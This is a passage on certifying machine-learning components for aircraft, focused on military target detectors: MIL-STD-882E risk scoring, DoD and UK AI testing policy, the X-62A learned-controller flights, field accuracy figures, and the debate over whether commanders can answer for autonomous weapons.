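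Luettig and colleagues conclude that the standards need updating. Current safety guidance defines an error as a mistake by a person or in the requirements, design or implementation. A detector that meets a requirement of 98% accuracy will still be wrong 2% of the time, and its performance can decline when the surroundings change, even if nobody has made such a mistake. The existing process can account for such failures by requiring a monitor. Including the network's failure rate in the calculation for the whole aircraft would require new rules and a sound way to estimate that rate.

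ED-324/ARP6983 is a compromise between these positions. It adds a process for the learned component and leaves the surrounding standards for systems, software and hardware in place. In their 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. These are compatible only if the requirement itself permits some wrong answers. Failing to detect another aircraft would then not be a software defect if such misses stayed within the permitted rate, and the system's designers would have to make sure that the aircraft carrying the network could tolerate them.

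This is close to the approach of Durand and colleagues, who give a learned function both an assurance level and a failure probability. It is the more convincing view for perception, because review cannot produce a detector that never errs. It also makes the amount of test evidence the central question. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that NASA researchers consider necessary, from the choice of data to tests of the installed network, but does not specify how much is sufficient at each level of criticality, so an applicant still has to negotiate that amount with the authority.

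## Testing and approval of military systems

Armed services often approve the systems they order, whereas civil manufacturers must convince an outside authority that their systems are safe. If an armed service needs a capability, a senior official can accept a known risk and approve a network that falls short of the usual requirements. Test evidence also becomes outdated sooner than it does for civil systems, because adversaries try to create the conditions in which the system fails.

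### Approval by the service itself

The European law behind EASA's rules excludes military aircraft, as de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart explain in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. The European Defence Agency has developed common airworthiness requirements, but each country regulates its own military aircraft.

The US Army certifies its own equipment as safe, suitable for its task and supportable before soldiers receive it. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes this process from inside the Army's aviation safety office and calls current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to systems that use AI.

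An adversary can also change how often each condition occurs, which makes an average failure rate misleading. Suppose a detector misses 2% of missile launchers in the open and 60% of those under a certain camouflage net. If the net appears in 1% of the test images, the average miss rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 2.6%

An adversary who discovers that a neural network misses 60% of launchers covered by nets can put a net over every launcher. The overall miss rate then rises to 60%, although the network has not changed. A military tester therefore needs to know the failure rate in the worst condition an adversary can create, as well as the average failure rate.

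### A target detector under MIL-STD-882E

US programmes assess safety with the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. The categories below come from the original 2012 text.

If an uncrewed aircraft uses a detector to find missile launchers in infrared images, one hazard is that the detector labels a civilian lorry as a launcher and someone attacks the lorry. Under the standard, a mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a single death, whereas the FAA's definition for large aeroplanes generally involves several deaths.

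The programme then estimates how likely the mishap is. Suppose the detector mislabels one lorry in 1,000, the operator overlooks 5% of these errors, and every overlooked error leads to an attack. The probability of a wrong attack is then 1 in 20,000 per lorry, or 1 in 100 per sortie if the aircraft surveys 200 lorries each time. Over a life of 100 sorties, the probability of at least one wrong attack is

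1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In the standard's words, this is "likely to occur sometime" in the life of the aircraft, which makes it at least an occasional mishap. An occasional, catastrophic mishap is a high risk. Reducing its probability to less than one in a million would still leave a medium risk. The risk from a potentially fatal mishap falls below medium only if the programme eliminates the hazard.

Under the standard, designers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design, add engineered safeguards, add warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for a hazard that could kill. A second sensor would therefore be a better remedy than telling operators to check every launcher twice.

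Software gets an additional assessment because, according to the standard, its failure probability is too difficult to estimate from past data. The programme assigns the software a control category based on how much it can do before anyone intervenes. This category and the severity together give a criticality index, which sets how deeply the programme must analyse and test the software (the level of rigour). The table applies the scheme to four versions of the detector, all with catastrophic severity. The last column follows the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020).

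| Role of the detector | Control category | Criticality index | Analysis required, besides in-depth safety testing | Risk if the analysis or testing is incomplete | Who accepts that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the operator information, but safety does not depend on the operator acting on it | 4 | 3 | Requirements and architecture | Medium | Programme manager |
| Proposes an attack that an operator must complete, with redundant independent checks | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious | Programme executive officer |
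| Starts an attack that an independent safeguard has time to stop | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| Attacks with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High | The service's acquisition executive |

A representative of the future users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The second row applies only if the operator has independent information. An operator who sees only the detector's bounding box and has a few seconds to decide provides little redundancy.

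For the last two versions, the programme has to analyse the code. This yields little for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on the weights. A programme that cannot complete the analysis meaningfully can record a high risk and ask the acquisition executive to accept it. Civil certification has no comparable route. Accepting the risk makes the executive answerable for the decision, but does not make the detector less likely to mislabel a lorry.

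Mutuel proposes supplementing the usual hazard analysis with system-theoretic process analysis, which also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe if it is omitted, performed when it shouldn't be, performed at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time. For the detector, this would include a correct box that stays on the display after the launcher has driven away and a lorry has taken its place. An Army trial of the method on a planned family of aircraft found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. Mutuel considers the method helpful but not a complete solution.

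MIL-STD-882F, the planned successor to the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E, is meant to include AI. In a 2024 briefing, the Department of Defense said it planned a review of gaps in the existing standard that autumn, after which the Air Force would draft the new version in increments.

### What US and UK policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Tests must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding. A detector that only proposes targets to an operator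 does not normally need this review.

The directive requires regression tests after a change to the system. These repeat earlier tests to check that safety features still work, and they must also identify any new operating states. This suits conventional software, where a change might add a state such as "return to base", but a retrained detector can make new mistakes without gaining any new states.

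The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to consider that training a neural network several times on the same data may produce different models. Besides the usual training and validation sets, it calls for two test sets. Developers and testers share one to check that they measure performance in the same way. Testers withhold the other from developers and include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions in it.

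Contracts should give testers access to the training data, settings and trained weights. Test plans must state when and how often the developers train the model, and must track versions of the data and the model. Testers also consider whether compressing or converting the network for the computer it will run on changes its behaviour. They also try to deceive the network or corrupt its data.

This makes it possible to trace a requirement to a model's capabilities and data, as in civil learning assurance, but not to individual weights. To assess understanding, testers check whether users can interpret the system's decisions and predict its actions, including when it leaves its expected limits. They can test this in experiments with operators, without using heat maps.

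Before fielding, the programme manager must define what will trigger new tests. Testers also support monitoring after fielding, so that the military service can detect a shift in the input data and return to an earlier version if performance drops. The manual sets no limit on how much two versions may disagree. It also excludes reinforcement learning until test methods mature, which leaves out many learned controllers.

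Two newer Department of Defense guidebooks cover testing during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes tests of calibrated trust, meaning operators rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies. *DT&E of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers autonomous systems, recommends assurance cases, run-time assurance and adversarial testing. It also proposes certifying a system task by task, which would let a service approve a detector for ships before approving it for vehicles.

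The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for project teams and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for carrying them out. Teams must verify and validate a system throughout its life and review the evidence again after retraining or a change of use. People who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role, so a commander and a maintenance engineer may need different explanations. Like the American manual, JSP 936 leaves numerical limits to each project.

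### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, so a manufacturer would have to check whether a revision has replaced the January 2023 requirements described above.

Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks to American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower change that would tighten the directive's definitions.

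In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued the manual, to cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It previously had 94 staff, according to press accounts. The services run most operational tests themselves, and the office independently checks their plans and results. With about half the staff, it has less capacity for these checks, while the manual calls for more work on data, model versions and testing after deployment.

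A proposal in Congress would help investigators learn from failures in service. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a programme through which military personnel and contractors could report AI systems that cause unintended harm, operate outside their approved limits or perform much worse than expected. Reportable incidents would include events that could foreseeably have caused harm, so a wrong target label that an operator caught in time might count.

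### Where civil guidance fits military aircraft

Two studies from Germany examine whether the civil process for learned components works for military aircraft. Capdevila Llompart's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023), finds that military rules lag behind civil ones. It uses a camera system for air-to-air refuelling as a worked example and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement. De Cacqueray and colleagues, who work at Airbus, apply the draft civil standard ED-324/ARP6983 to two hypothetical systems.

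The first system helps automate refuelling by finding an F-15 or F-16 behind a tanker aircraft and drawing a box around it. The civil process suits this system well because the safety assessment assigns the detector level D and the engineers can list the aircraft types, backgrounds and lighting conditions. In the example requirements, each of four lighting conditions accounts for a quarter of the images. Real refuelling videos do not cover all the conditions, so the remaining images have to come from a simulator.

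The second system recognises vehicles, buildings and weapons from an uncrewed aircraft and passes the results to a human operator. De Cacqueray and colleagues give it level E, the level for functions with no effect on safety. This level makes sense for airworthiness, because a wrong label does not make the aircraft crash. Under MIL-STD-882E, however, the same detector could contribute to a catastrophic mishap if the operator attacked the wrong vehicle. A military service that relied only on the civil level would require almost no assurance that the labels are correct. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend following the full learning process, to make the system effective and available.

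Their example also shows how easily a condition can be lost as requirements become more detailed. The system requirements include desert, but the more detailed list for the detector names only snow, forest, sea, mountains and towns. The data requirements follow the detector's list and give each environment a fifth of the images, so a data set could meet them without containing any images of desert. The example is only an illustration, and the process includes a review that should catch the omission.

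Other difficulties are specific to military use. A customer may keep the details of a mission secret, so the developers may train and test for the wrong conditions. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest involving the customer in training. An enemy may also use decoys and infrared jammers, so they put decoys in 10% of the ordinary images and 40% of those that test robustness. This helps only if the enemy's decoys resemble the ones in the images.

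Detectors will need frequent updates as new decoys appear, perhaps more often than the civil approval process can handle. A military service that retrains its detector every month has at most a month to check each version for new errors.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. In a DARPA programme, learned controllers began flying it in December 2022. In September 2023 it manoeuvred against a crewed F-16, first from defensive and offensive positions and then nose to nose. According to the Air Force, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

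The aircraft follows the run-time assurance pattern, with pilots as part of the backup. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned controller, and the Air Force states that they did not need to during the dogfights. The aircraft can also disconnect its experimental controls and return to its normal ones when it exceeds set limits.

The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They tested new versions in simulation before flying them, and the Associated Press reported in 2024 that flight data then went back into the simulator. The Air Force's public account does not give the criteria a new version had to meet, so an outside certifier cannot tell how much of the safety came from testing the controller and how much came from the pilots and the limits placed on it.

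In December 2022, DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulated results, which showed why simulation was not enough. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a pilot taking over, the upper 95% bound on the rate of such interventions would be about 13% per flight, assuming the software was the same every time. The flights are good evidence that a service can safely test a changing controller with a pilot on board, but weak evidence for removing the pilot.

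### Recognition in the field

Publicly available accuracy figures for target recognition come mainly from press accounts, which rarely describe the test images or how the testers counted errors. In 2021 *Defense One* reported remarks by an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, about an experimental detector trained to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. On images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores suggested 90%. An operator who used those scores to decide which detections to check would have checked too few.

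Maven is a US system that detects military objects in images and other data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that it identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that its accuracy fell to roughly 30% in snow. A commander who knew only the 60% figure would trust the system too much in snow.

The Department of Defense announced in 2021 that the uncrewed ship Nomad had travelled 4,421 nautical miles, 98% of them in autonomous mode. The other 2% is about 88 nautical miles. If people took over in the harbours and the Panama Canal, the 98% figure is little evidence of how the ship handles close traffic, where a collision is most likely.

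Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and a second one ran into it and jumped over its deck. Sources told Reuters that software faults and human error were to blame. The report does not trace the collision to a neural network, so it is evidence about testing several autonomous boats together rather than about learned perception.

### Whether a commander can answer for the system

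Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon makes a choice that neither its programmer nor its commander could foresee or control. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

Schmitt (2013) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a human still decides to use the weapon and is responsible for that decision. Commanders already use weapons whose workings they don't understand in detail. An artillery officer can't predict where one shell will land but knows from firing trials how widely shells scatter. On this view, realistic tests and experience with a detector can give a commander the same kind of knowledge.

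Neural network errors are only partly comparable to the scatter of artillery shells. Shells scatter more or less independently, so a few bad shots tend to average out. Copies of one network share their mistakes, so if one labels a certain lorry as a launcher, the others will probably do the same from a similar angle. An enemy may also be able to cause such mistakes by repainting a vehicle, which would not usually make shells scatter more.

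Readable software does not necessarily let a commander foresee a failure, even if investigators can explain it months later. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its flight matched the programmed criteria. Engineers could read those criteria, but the Patriot crew had little time to question the result.

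Meeting Sparrow's objection therefore requires explaining, before the system is used, the conditions under which it is likely to fail. Current heat maps do not reliably show these conditions. Repeatable inference helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but a commander could still be unable to anticipate a mistake that the network repeats exactly.

Schmitt's position requires less explanation but more repeatability than its supporters may expect. Trial results and operators' experience apply only to the version of the network they came from. If the developers retrain the network, the service has to compare the old and new versions object by object and tell operators which habits no longer apply. If the enemy changes its camouflage, the earlier results may not apply even if the network's weights stay the same.

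The Associated Press reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and afterwards said he would trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight could show him how the controller manoeuvred, but not how often a target detector would confuse a lorry with a launcher. The person who formally accepts that risk needs separate error rates for snow, unfamiliar angles and camouflage.
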